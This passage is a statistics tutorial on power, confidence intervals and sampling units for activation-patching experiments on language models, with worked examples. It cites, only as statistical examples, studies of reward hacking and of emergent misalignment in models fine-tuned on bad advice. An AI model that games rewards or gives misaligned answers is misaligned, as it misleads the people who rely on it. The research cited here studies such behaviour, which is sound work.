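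Showing that a patch and its control have different effects requires comparing them directly. Testing each separately against zero is not enough, even if only the patch is significant, because one p-value can fall just below 0.05 and the other just above. Basavaraj and Kumar trained small language models from eight random seeds, each in three versions: unchanged, with one component removed from the output of every attention head, and with an arbitrary direction removed instead. The targeted removal lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats (p = 0.002), while the arbitrary one raised it by 0.0011 (p = 0.20). Only their direct, seed-by-seed comparison of the two removals, which found a difference of 0.0040 nats (p = 0.002), supports the claim that the direction matters.

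A random control also brings in a second source of chance, because another random vector or another unrelated prompt would have given a different effect. Averaging several controls per pair reduces it. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patches three token positions at once and, as one control, replaces the activation at one of them with the activation from another item, averaging over ten donor items each time. Miller's formula covers this case, although he wrote it for repeated answers to the same question:

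$$n = 7.85\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between prompt pairs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between controls on the same pair, and $K$ is the number of controls per pair. In the landmark example, suppose 0.8 of the total variance of 2.08 comes from the choice of control. With ten controls per pair, the variance falls to 1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36, and the study needs 13 pairs instead of 19. A hundred controls per pair would reduce the number by only about one more pair, because extra controls don't reduce the variance between prompt pairs.

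### Flip rates and discordant pairs

A single flip shows that the patch can change an answer, so there is little need to test the flip rate against zero. Comparing it with a control is again more useful. Each pair has four possible outcomes: both patches flip the answer, neither does, only the real patch does, or only the control does. Pairs in the first two groups show no difference between the patches. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the *discordant pairs*, where only one patch flips the answer. If the two patches are equally effective, each should flip the answer on about half of these pairs.

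Suppose the real patch alone flips 35% of pairs, the control alone flips 5%, both flip another 5%, and neither flips the rest. The real patch then flips 40% of pairs in total, and the control flips 10%. The two patches disagree on 40% of pairs, and seven out of eight of these discordant pairs favor the real patch. With 12 discordant pairs, an exact test is significant when at least 10 fall on the same side, which gives a calculated power of 82%. A study of 30 prompt pairs would produce 12 discordant pairs on average, but some studies would get only 8 or 9, and the calculated overall power is about 71%. It reaches 80% at about 36 prompt pairs.

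A less lopsided split takes far more pairs to detect. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, compares how often a model refuses each of two matched prompts. Detecting a 3:1 split takes about 30 discordant pairs, meaning pairs in which the model refuses only one of the prompts, so a set of 50 pairs is enough only if at least 60% are discordant. This part of the protocol was increased from 30 pairs to 50 because of the power analysis, but it can still detect only strong asymmetries.

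Language-model research has long used test sets that are too small to reliably detect the differences it reports. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two models agree on 90% of 500 test items and the new model is 2 points more accurate. Of the roughly 50 items on which they disagree, the new model gets about 30 right and the old model about 20. The power to detect this difference is about 25%, and reaching nearly 80% takes 2,000 items. The paper also estimates a minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points for the smallest test in GLUE, a set of language benchmarks, which has 147 items. Papers that claimed a new record on that test had reported an average improvement of 1.7 points.

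Counting flips discards the size of each shift, so a study with few prompt pairs will usually have more power if it tests logit effects instead, as long as both measures suit the claim.

### Simulating power from a pilot

The formulas assume that effects are roughly normal. Card and colleagues recommend a more general method, which is to simulate the planned study many times and count how often it succeeds. Adapted to patch effects from a pilot, the procedure is:

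1. Choose the statistical test, a number of pairs $n$ and the smallest effect of interest $\delta$.
2. Subtract the pilot's mean from each pilot effect and add $\delta$. The shifted values keep the pilot's spread and have the mean that the study should detect.
3. Draw $n$ of the shifted values at random, with replacement.
4. Run the test on the draw, and record the estimate and the p-value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. Power is the share of repetitions in which the result is significant and has the right sign.
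6. Change $n$ and start again from step 3, until the power reaches 80%.

With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation error in an estimated power of 80% is about 0.4 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the pilot. The second step, adding a constant, does not suit every component. For the head that acts on one pair in ten, it would give every pair an effect, so it makes more sense to keep the zeros and vary the fraction of pairs on which the head acts.

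For that head, the formula also overestimates power with few pairs and underestimates it with many. With ten pairs, the t-test is significant only if at least four respond, which happens 1.3% of the time, but the normal calculation gives a power of about 16%. With 73 pairs, four responses are still enough, and the power is 94% rather than 80% (arithmetic).

Simulation can also reproduce the structure of the data. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in markets, avoids closed-form formulas because they would ignore the correlation within its 12 groups and substantially overstate its power. The study's least precise outcome was the mean, because a few market crashes dominated the variance. Patch effects in logits can have similar outliers. A simulation shows whether a median or a trimmed mean would need fewer pairs, though these don't measure the same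 quantity as the mean.

#### Why five pilot pairs are too few

A simulation or formula for the number of pairs needs an estimate of the standard deviation, and a five-pair pilot gives an imprecise one. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the pilot's estimate. The required number of pairs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a pilot that points to 34 pairs is compatible with a true requirement of anywhere from 14 to about 260. In addition, 59% of five-pair pilots underestimate the standard deviation. These figures are all calculated, assuming normally distributed effects. If a component affects only a small share of prompts, five pairs may not include any of them.

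Clinical researchers face the same problem when they plan a trial from a small pilot. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a correction by Browne, who plans from an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate itself:

$$s_{\text{planning}}^2 = \frac{k}{\chi^2_{0.20,\,k}}\;s_{\text{pilot}}^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of pilot pairs minus one, and $\chi^2_{0.20,\,k}$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls 20% of the time. With this adjustment, at least 80% of studies have the planned power or more. With five pilot pairs, the factor is 2.43, which raises the required number of pairs from 34 to about 79. The factor is 1.39 with 20 pilot pairs and 1.21 with 50 (own calculations).

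In the simulations of *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, 80% of the studies planned with this correction were larger than necessary, by up to 50% when the pilot was small. The extra size is a serious expense for a clinical trial, but a patching study with a few activations to test needs only some additional model runs, so it has little reason to skip the correction.

The required number of pairs should be based on the smallest effect of interest rather than a pilot's mean effect, which can be imprecise. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had a pilot of 42 pairs with a mean effect of 0.119 and a standard deviation of 0.309. These figures gave a required sample of 55 pairs. But the 95% interval around the pilot's mean runs from about 0.02 to 0.22, and if the true effect were 0.06, the study would need about 210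 pairs by the same calculation. The study later ran 468 pairs, but they came from only 36 tasks and so were not 468 independent observations.

#### Power computed from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, a researcher may compute the power of the finished study by putting the observed effect into the power formula. This adds no information, because the p-value already determines the observed power. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* shows, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. If the true effect equals an estimate exactly at the significance threshold, half of all repetitions will reach significance.

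Earlier, ten invented pairs with a mean of 0.3 logits and a standard error of 0.52 gave a p-value of about 0.6. Their observed power, which is calculated by treating the observed effect as the true one, works out to about 8%. Every study with that p-value and number of pairs has the same observed power, whether or not the patch does anything, so the 8% doesn't explain the null result. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists calculating power this way among common reporting errors.

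The observed standard deviation can be used with an effect size chosen in advance to check whether the study could have detected an effect of that size. In this example, the standard deviation of 1.64 logits gives a minimum detectable effect of about 1.6 logits for ten pairs. The confidence interval shows more directly which effects remain plausible. Showing that an effect is absent takes a separate calculation.

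#### Adding pairs until the result is significant

Patching runs take little compute, so a researcher can test ten pairs, check the p-value, and add ten more if it is too high. Card and colleagues warn that someone who keeps doing this can always get a significant result eventually. Checking just five times, at equal intervals, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14% (arithmetic).

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides an alternative to fixing the number of pairs in advance: *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever the study stops. They require a score with known limits, such as a probability or a flip, and a stated distribution of both inputs and interventions. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of pairs, but are useful when the researcher has no good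 estimate of the spread. Otherwise, a fixed number of pairs is simpler and usually smaller.

### What low power does to a positive result

With few prompt pairs, only an unusually large estimate can reach significance, so the significant estimates are mostly too large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calls it a fallacy to find a significant result especially convincing because the effect showed up in a small sample.

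Suppose the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations and the study has ten pairs. Its power is about 14%. If the sample standard deviation is close to the true one, the mean has to exceed 0.72 standard deviations to be significant, which is 2.4 times the true effect. An accurate estimate would not be significant at all. The sample standard deviation also varies, and when it happens to be small, a smaller mean can pass. Averaged over all significant results, the exaggeration is about 2.5 (all arithmetic):

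| Pairs | Power for a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 90 | 80% | 1.1 |

Card and colleagues found the same pattern in their example. With 500 test items, significant differences exaggerated the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, and with 2,000 items the factor was 1.1. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error. The paper gives a factor of about 2.9 at 13% power, for a test that treats the standard error as known.

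At still lower power, a significant estimate may also have the wrong sign. With ten pairs and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, only about 2% of significant results do. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, power drops to 6% and about one significant result in five has the wrong sign (arithmetic). *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports a similar case from Gelman and Carlin, also with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them had the wrong sign. In a patching study, a wrong sign would make a component that supports the answer appear to suppress it.

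Confidence intervals only partly solve this problem. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. The 95% rate holds only across all studies, including those without significant results. Reporting every patch, whatever its p-value, avoids this distortion.

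Measurements on a video benchmark show that small samples can mislead. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared methods for choosing which frames of a long video a model sees. One combination of methods gained 6.5 points over evenly spaced frames on the first 200 questions, but only 1.7 points on all 900. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because Lin had also used those 200 questions during development. A second check avoided that problem by repeatedly drawing 200 of the 900 questions at random. In 35.8% of the draws, the measured difference had the opposite sign from the difference on the full set. The minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5.

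An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. Suppose a ten-pair pilot gives a significant effect of 0.75 standard deviations when the true effect is 0.3. A researcher who plans from that estimate will run 16 pairs when 90 pairs are needed, which gives a power of about 20% (arithmetic). The follow-up will probably find no significant effect, and the researcher may conclude that the patch does not generalize when the first estimate was too high.

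## What can ten prompt pairs or fewer show?

Small studies mislead most when the effect is weak or uneven, but even ten pairs provide some information if a patch changes the model's answer every time. In the activation transplant by Galeone and colleagues, code fences disappeared from the model's output in 10 of 10 trials. The strength of this evidence depends on what they transplanted, which questions they used and what controls they ran.

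### The JSON transplant

Gemma 2-2B wrapped every answer in code fences when Galeone and colleagues asked it for JSON, but never when they also told it not to use fences. Their format experiments used matched prompts for the two formats on 32 arithmetic questions such as "What is 73+28?", which were trivial so that difficult content would not interfere with the format. For the transplant, they replaced the full residual stream at layers 20 to 25, the last six of the model's 26 layers, with that of a run that produced JSON without fences. The model's preference between an opening brace and a code fence takes shape in these layers.

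The paper reports success "10/10 times across Gemma 2-2B and Gemma 3-1B", which could mean ten trials on each model or ten in total. The rest of the paper does not clarify this, and its list of models omits Gemma 3-1B. It is also unclear whether each trial used a different question.

The location of the patch may even have guaranteed the result. After layer 25, Gemma 2-2B only converts the residual stream into logits. If the patch replaced the output of layer 25 at the last token, the next token had to match the clean run, whatever the question. Ten successes would then follow from the model's architecture and reveal little about how it represents format. A patch at layer 20 alone could have failed, because several later layers would still process the change.

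### Exact limits on the flip rate

Suppose that the patch could have failed, and that the ten trials used ten questions drawn at random from a larger set. If the true flip rate is $p$, ten flips in ten have probability $p^{10}$. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out rates that would make a result this high less than 2.5% likely:

$$p_L^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L = 0.025^{1/10} = 0.69$$

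Ten flips in ten are compatible with any flip rate from 69% to 100% at 95% confidence. A researcher who wants only a lower limit can allow the full 5% error on that side, which raises the limit to 74%. The two-sided lower limit for each model is 69% if Galeone and colleagues ran ten trials on each, and 48% if they ran five.

| Number of pairs | Lower limit if all flip | Upper limit if none flips |
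|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 32 | 89% | 11% |
| 72 | 95% | 5% |

A single failure makes a large difference at this size. Nine flips in ten have a lower limit of 55%.

When all ten of ten pairs flip, the standard error is zero, and a bootstrap doesn't fix this because every resample also contains ten flips. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the usual standard error both contained the true success rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% standard-error interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This interval can also extend above 100%, as it does for eight flips in ten, where its upper limit is 105%.

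Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the data come in. For ten flips in ten, both have a lower limit of about 72%, slightly above the exact interval's 69%, but with a weaker guarantee. If the true rate equaled the Wilson limit, ten flips in ten would occur 3.9% of the time rather than 2.5%. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their simulations over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact interval keeps its error rate at or below 5% for every true rate, so it is the safer choice for a study whose main result is a count of all or none.

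These limits apply only to questions like those Galeone and colleagues used, which were short sums with a request for JSON. For such questions, the true rate is probably well above 69%, because the model responds to them almost identically. In a related experiment, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream to suppress the fences. Every answer kept its fences at strengths below 2.5, and every answer lost them above 3.5. But the more alike the questions are, the less we can infer from them about longer outputs or JSON that contains code. Running the transplant on all 32 questions would raise the lower limit to 89%, though it would still apply only to short sums like these.

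### Controls that belong to another experiment

Galeone and colleagues also ran controls for the experiment in which they added the *format direction*, a vector equal to the difference between the model's output weights for an opening brace and for a code fence. They tested 100 random directions and 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and none of the 110 affected the fences. These controls did not cover the transplant.

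Even for that experiment, the random directions are a weak control. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A random vector with a strength of 3.5 therefore moves the state only about 0.07 along the format direction, far less than the 2.5 or more needed to remove the fences, so one would expect zero effects in 100. The ten token-pair directions are a harder test because they also come from the output weights, but zero effects in ten is still consistent with up to 31% of such directions having an effect.

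Neither control tests the effect of transplanting the wrong state. Replacing the whole residual stream with an unrelated one could remove the fences simply by corrupting the output. A suitable control would transplant the state from another run that produced fences. A transplant should also count as successful only if the output is valid JSON with the right answer. Galeone and colleagues report validity and correctness for the added direction, but for the transplant they report only that the fences disappeared.

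Using different sums in the two runs would also check whether the patch transfers content along with format. For example, the source prompt could contain 73+28 and the target prompt 15+9. If the patched run gives 24 in clean JSON, only the format transferred, but if it gives 101, the content transferred too.

### When none of the pairs flips

If a patch flips the answer in none of ten prompt pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its true flip rate runs from 0 to 31%, which is as wide as the interval when all ten flip. A patch with a true flip rate of 25% would still flip none of the ten pairs 5.6% of the time.

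To conclude that a patch flips at most 5% of answers, a researcher needs only an upper limit, so a one-sided calculation is enough. If the true rate is 5%, the probability of no flips in $n$ pairs is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 0.05 at 59 pairs:

$$0.95^{58} = 0.051 \qquad 0.95^{59} = 0.048$$

If no pair flips, dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives an approximate upper limit on the flip rate, which is about 5% for 59 pairs and 30% for ten. The exact one-sided 95% limit for ten pairs is slightly lower, at 26%. If one of the 59 pairs flips, the experiment can no longer show that the rate is below 5%. A design that allows for one flip needs 93 pairs.

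### The sign-flip test and its smallest p-value

For patch effects in logits, the *sign-flip test* uses the size of each effect and does not assume that the effects are normally distributed. If the patch has no systematic effect, each measured effect could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The first five of the ten invented landmark pairs had effects of 3.5, 1.2, 4.1, 0.3 and 2.6 logits. The test then takes five steps:

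1. Compute the mean effect, which is 2.34 logits.
2. List every way of giving each of the five effects a plus or a minus sign. There are $2^5 = 32$ patterns.
3. Compute the mean for each pattern.
4. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as 2.34. Only two qualify: all plus and all minus.
5. Divide this count by the number of patterns. The two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

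Five pairs cannot give a smaller two-sided p-value, however large the effects are. In general, the minimum is $2/2^n$:

| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

A two-sided sign-flip test with five pairs therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Six pairs can, but only if all six effects have the same sign. The sixth landmark pair had an effect of −0.8, and including it raises the p-value to 0.094. With all ten pairs, the p-value is 0.008.

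*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) includes an even smaller example, a pilot with three pairs of training runs. The differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three are positive, but the two-sided p-value is 0.25, and the 95% t interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

A t-test on the first five landmark pairs gives a p-value of 0.03, about half that of the sign-flip test. It can go lower because it assumes normally distributed effects, which five numbers are too few to check. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that the sign-flip test's false-positive rate is exact for small samples if the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. This symmetry is plausible when comparing a patch with a control, because if the two are interchangeable, swapping their labels only reverses the sign of the difference. It is less certain when comparing a patch with zero, because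 a component that acts strongly on a few prompts can have lopsided effects.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the label-swapping argument to pairs of training runs. In each pair, two copies of a small model learned from the scores of judge models that had been given different favorite animals. Kim and Choi tested whether the preference passed to the learner in 46 conditions, with 8 to 28 pairs in each. The sign-flip test and a t-test both found an effect in the same 18 conditions. All 18 had at least 16 pairs, so this agreement does not show that the tests are interchangeable with five pairs. Kim and Choi describe effects in the other conditions as undetected rather than absent.

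### Using a coarse p-value as support

Effect size can be a better basis for judging a small study, because so few p-values are possible. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set minimum or maximum effect sizes in advance and treated coarse permutation tests as supporting evidence.

In one experiment, Nadaf tested whether the directions that represent a reckless speaker inside a model are just the directions that represent writing style. The overlap between the two sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18, below the required limit of 0.30. The reckless-speaker directions from different subject areas overlapped with each other 2.8 times as much as with the style directions, and the test required more than twice as much.

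The permutation test could add little to this because, with four subject areas, there were only 70 ways to relabel the data, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. Nadaf estimated the p-values from random relabelings and got 0.015 for style and 0.009 for a similar comparison with topic. The second is below the minimum only because of random error in the estimate. A sign-flip test on ten pairs has 1,024 patterns, so a researcher can list them all and avoid this error.

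A result with a tiny p-value can also fail a threshold fixed in advance. Nadaf compared a model trained on four subject areas together with one made by merging the effects of training on each area separately. The first favored misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more, with the lowest p-value that 10,000 random draws can give. But Nadaf reports that the effect falls short of the minimum set before the experiment, which was about 44 nats.

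The same approach would suit a patching study with five pairs. Before the first run, the researcher could require a normalized effect of at least 0.5 on every pair and no more than 0.1 for the control patch. Even if all five pairs pass, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The share of other pairs that would also pass remains very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for five passes out of five extends down to 48%.

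### Confidence intervals for five pairs

The simplest version of the bootstrap works worst on small samples, although the bootstrap is popular for them. For the first five landmark pairs, the 95% t interval for the mean runs from 0.4 to 4.3 logits. A percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled means, gives 1.1 to 3.6 logits, which looks more precise even though it uses the same five numbers.

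Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains where the missing width goes. For five roughly symmetric effects, the ratio of the two widths is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{5}} \times \frac{1.96}{2.78} = 0.894 \times 0.706 = 0.63$$

The factor of 0.894 comes from treating the five effects as the whole population when resampling. The effects lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, and the bootstrap does not correct for this. The factor of 0.706 comes from effectively using the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 2.78 that five pairs require.

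If the effects are normally distributed, an interval this narrow misses the true mean 7.7% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so a nominal 95% interval contains the mean only about 85% of the time. With ten pairs, the interval is 82% as wide as the t interval and contains the mean about 90% of the time.

For five to ten pairs, the t interval is the better default. In Hesterberg's simulations with normal data, it did very well, as did the *bootstrap t*, which resamples the t statistic instead of the mean. With strongly skewed data, every method missed the true mean too often on the side of the long tail, but the bootstrap t came closest to the stated error rate. The bootstrap t is awkward to use with five pairs because some resamples contain the same pair five times, which makes their standard error zero. Hesterberg also describes a percentile interval that uses more extreme percentiles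 because the ordinary one is too narrow, but it still performs poorly with five observations.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* allows a claim of a small improvement only if a bias-corrected bootstrap interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. That kind of bootstrap interval has no correction for being too narrow, as Hesterberg notes, so the sign-flip test provides much of the protection against false claims. No result from five runs should pass, because the exact sign-flip p-value can't fall below 0.0625.

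The range from the smallest to the largest effect is a simpler summary that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For five randomly drawn pairs, this range contains the population median 93.75% of the time, missing it only when all five effects fall on the same side of it. For the landmark pairs, the range is 0.3 to 4.1 logits. With six pairs, the probability of containing the median rises to 97%.

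### What a few pairs can establish

One prompt pair is enough to show that an effect can occur, as long as the patch could have failed and a suitable control patch does fail. If the JSON transplant met those conditions, it would show that a state from the late layers can remove code fences.

Ten or fewer pairs can show that an effect is common only if nearly every pair flips and the pairs are a random sample from a narrow, clearly stated population. If ten pairs were sampled at random from short arithmetic questions, for example, and all ten flipped, that would support the claim that the transplant works on most such questions. It would not support "nearly all", because a transplant that works on 80% of questions would still flip all ten pairs about 11% of the time.

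Ten pairs are also too few for most comparisons of flip rates. Suppose one patch flips all ten pairs and a second patch, tried on the same ten, flips four. The patches disagree on six pairs, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.031. If the second patch flips five, the p-value is 0.0625, so a patch that works on half of the pairs would not differ significantly from one that works on all of them.

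Galeone and colleagues were more cautious when they steered Gemma 2-2B to refuse questions about invented places, facts and people. They tried six versions of a steering vector on 20 such questions, and refusal rates ranged from 80% to 90%. They attributed most of these differences to sampling noise, chose one version, and tested it on 115 harder questions, including two groups of 30 about invented things. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% in one group and from 13% to 60% in the other. A similar follow-up for the transplant would use several dozen prompts with longer and more varied JSON, and different questions in the source and target runs.

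## When are prompt pairs not independent observations?

Sample-size formulas assume independent pairs, but a file of patching results usually has more rows than independent pairs. Galeone and colleagues' 32 questions, for example, were all short sums, and a model that drops its code fences for 73+28 will very probably drop them for 15+9. The relevant count is the number of *sampling units*, the things the researcher chose independently of one another. A unit may be a single prompt pair or a template used to write twenty pairs.

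### How a few prompts become many rows

The easiest way to produce pairs is to swap names in one template. Thirty names give 870 ordered pairs for the sentence about John and Mary, but if the patch effect depends on the sentence's wording, all 870 pairs share that dependence and are not independent observations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuits for this task on 100 held-out prompts that all use the same ordering of the two name roles, so its result applies to that ordering. The study patches each prompt from three donors and averages the results into one measurement, which avoids the related mistake of counting them as three independent observations.

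In a well-known benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school math problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with an analysis that gives each template its own difficulty and resamples whole templates, and found a significant change in only 8. The comparison depends on the models' scores on the 100 original questions, and generating more variants does not make those scores more precise. The other 12 models may still have declined, since a test on 100 templates can miss a drop of a few points.

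Sampling many completions from one prompt inflates the count in the same way. Nadaf scored 2,100 answers from models fine-tuned on bad advice and found 27.7% of them misaligned, but the answers came from three training seeds and only 83 prompts. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit and gives an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating all the answers as independent would narrow it to 25.8% to 29.6%. When Nadaf removed a suspected set of directions from the model's activations during training, none of the answers were misaligned. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives an upper limit of 0.14%, but dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a limit of 3.6% on the share of such prompts that could still produce misaligned answers.

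Observations are also not independent when they reuse the same few prompts in different combinations. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) patches each pair in both directions, which is a useful check but adds no new prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* gets four records from each pair of prompts by using two responses and two directions.

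Ten prompts give 90 ordered pairs. Suppose the choice of source prompt accounts for 20% of the variance in the patch effect, the choice of target prompt for another 20%, and the particular combination for the rest. If a prompt's influence as a source is unrelated to its influence as a target, the variance of the mean, as a fraction of the variance of a single pair, is

$$\frac{0.2}{10} + \frac{0.2}{10} + \frac{0.6}{90} = 0.047$$

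The 90 pairs are therefore worth about 21 independent ones. That is still better than using each prompt once, which would give five pairs.

Repeated runs of the same prompts are the most misleading case because their results can differ so little. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared how well models solve permutation puzzles by reasoning alone and with a solver. They ran each condition three times at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles unaided and 89.7% with the solver, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8 and 1.2 points. Those figures imply a standardized effect of about 40, and the paper reports values above 30 for every model. Guo and colleagues warn against reading these as ordinary effect sizes, because the three runs reflect nondeterminism in the servers rather than independent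 sampling. Measured across puzzles, the same difference is about 1.6 standard deviations. They add that a paired test on the individual puzzles would have been stronger and needed no extra model calls, but they had not linked each puzzle's results across the two conditions.

When seeds change the training or the data, results can vary from seed to seed, so the seed should be treated as the independent observation. *Commutator Memory* (2026) tests a correction to preference training on six pairs of datasets, with three seeds and ten trials per seed. When the paper resamples all 30 trials as if they were independent, the 95% interval excludes zero for all six pairs. When it resamples seeds, the interval excludes zero for three. Even that count is generous, because three seeds allow only ten different resamples. The interval therefore covers roughly the range of the three seed averages, and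 with no true effect, all three averages would fall on the same side of zero a quarter of the time by chance.

### The design effect

A short derivation shows how much information grouped pairs contain. Suppose a study has $k$ templates with $m$ pairs each, so that $n = km$. The patch effect varies between pairs with variance $s^2$, and a share $\rho$ of that variance comes from the template. This share is also the correlation between two pairs from the same template. Averaging the $m$ pairs of one template reduces the part of the variance that differs between them but leaves the part they have in common:

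$$\rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,s^2}{m} = \frac{s^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Averaging over $k$ independent templates divides this by $k$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without the bracket, this is the usual variance of a mean. The bracket is the *design effect*, and dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent pairs that would estimate the mean with the same precision. With 5 templates, 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 pairs give about as much precision as 15 independent pairs.

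| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Design effect at a correlation of 0.3 | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 12.7 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

Doubling the pairs per template adds the equivalent of one independent pair, while doubling the templates adds 15. The equivalent number of independent pairs cannot exceed $k/\rho$, where $k$ is the number of templates and $\rho$ is the correlation between pairs from the same template. For five templates, this limit is about 17. Detecting a standardized effect of 0.5 takes 34 independent pairs, so five templates are too few at this correlation. Twenty templates with three pairs each give 60 pairs, equivalent to about 37 independent ones, which is enough.

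The calculation is sensitive to $\rho$, which a pilot with a few templates estimates poorly. The 100 pairs from five templates would be equivalent to 34 independent pairs at a correlation of 0.1, but only about 10 at 0.5. $\rho$ has to be the correlation between patch effects within a template, since templates can differ greatly in difficulty and still respond to a patch in the same way. A researcher who does not know the correlation can avoid the problem by writing more templates and using each one once or twice.

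*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows how much correlation can reduce the effective sample size. It sets a score threshold using 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. For setting that threshold, the solutions were equivalent to 812 independent ones by an estimate based on their correlation, and 1,290 by a fit to the bootstrap results. Keeping only one random solution per question removed the extra variation.

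### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

With equal numbers of pairs per template, the simplest remedy is to average the pairs within each template and treat the averages as the data. Suppose the ten invented landmark pairs had come from five templates with two pairs each:

| Template | Patch effects (logits) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 4.1 | 3.80 |
| B | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.75 |
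| C | 2.6, 3.0 | 2.80 |
| D | −0.8, 0.6 | −0.10 |
| E | 1.9, 3.6 | 2.75 |

The mean is still 2.0 logits, but the standard error rises from 0.52 to 0.72. With five averages instead of ten pairs, the multiplier for the 95% interval also rises, from 2.26 to 2.78. The interval widens from 0.8–3.2 to about 0.0–4.0 logits, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.05. The design effect accounts for the larger standard error but not the larger multiplier, so "worth about 15 pairs" slightly overstates the evidence from a study with five templates.

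For groups of unequal size, Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which for patch effects is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations from the mean within one template $c$. If they tend to have the same sign, their sum is large before it is squared, and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. For the landmark pairs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.65, which a correction for the small number of templates, $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$, raises to 0.72. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was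 only 1.1, so researchers have to measure the correction for each dataset.

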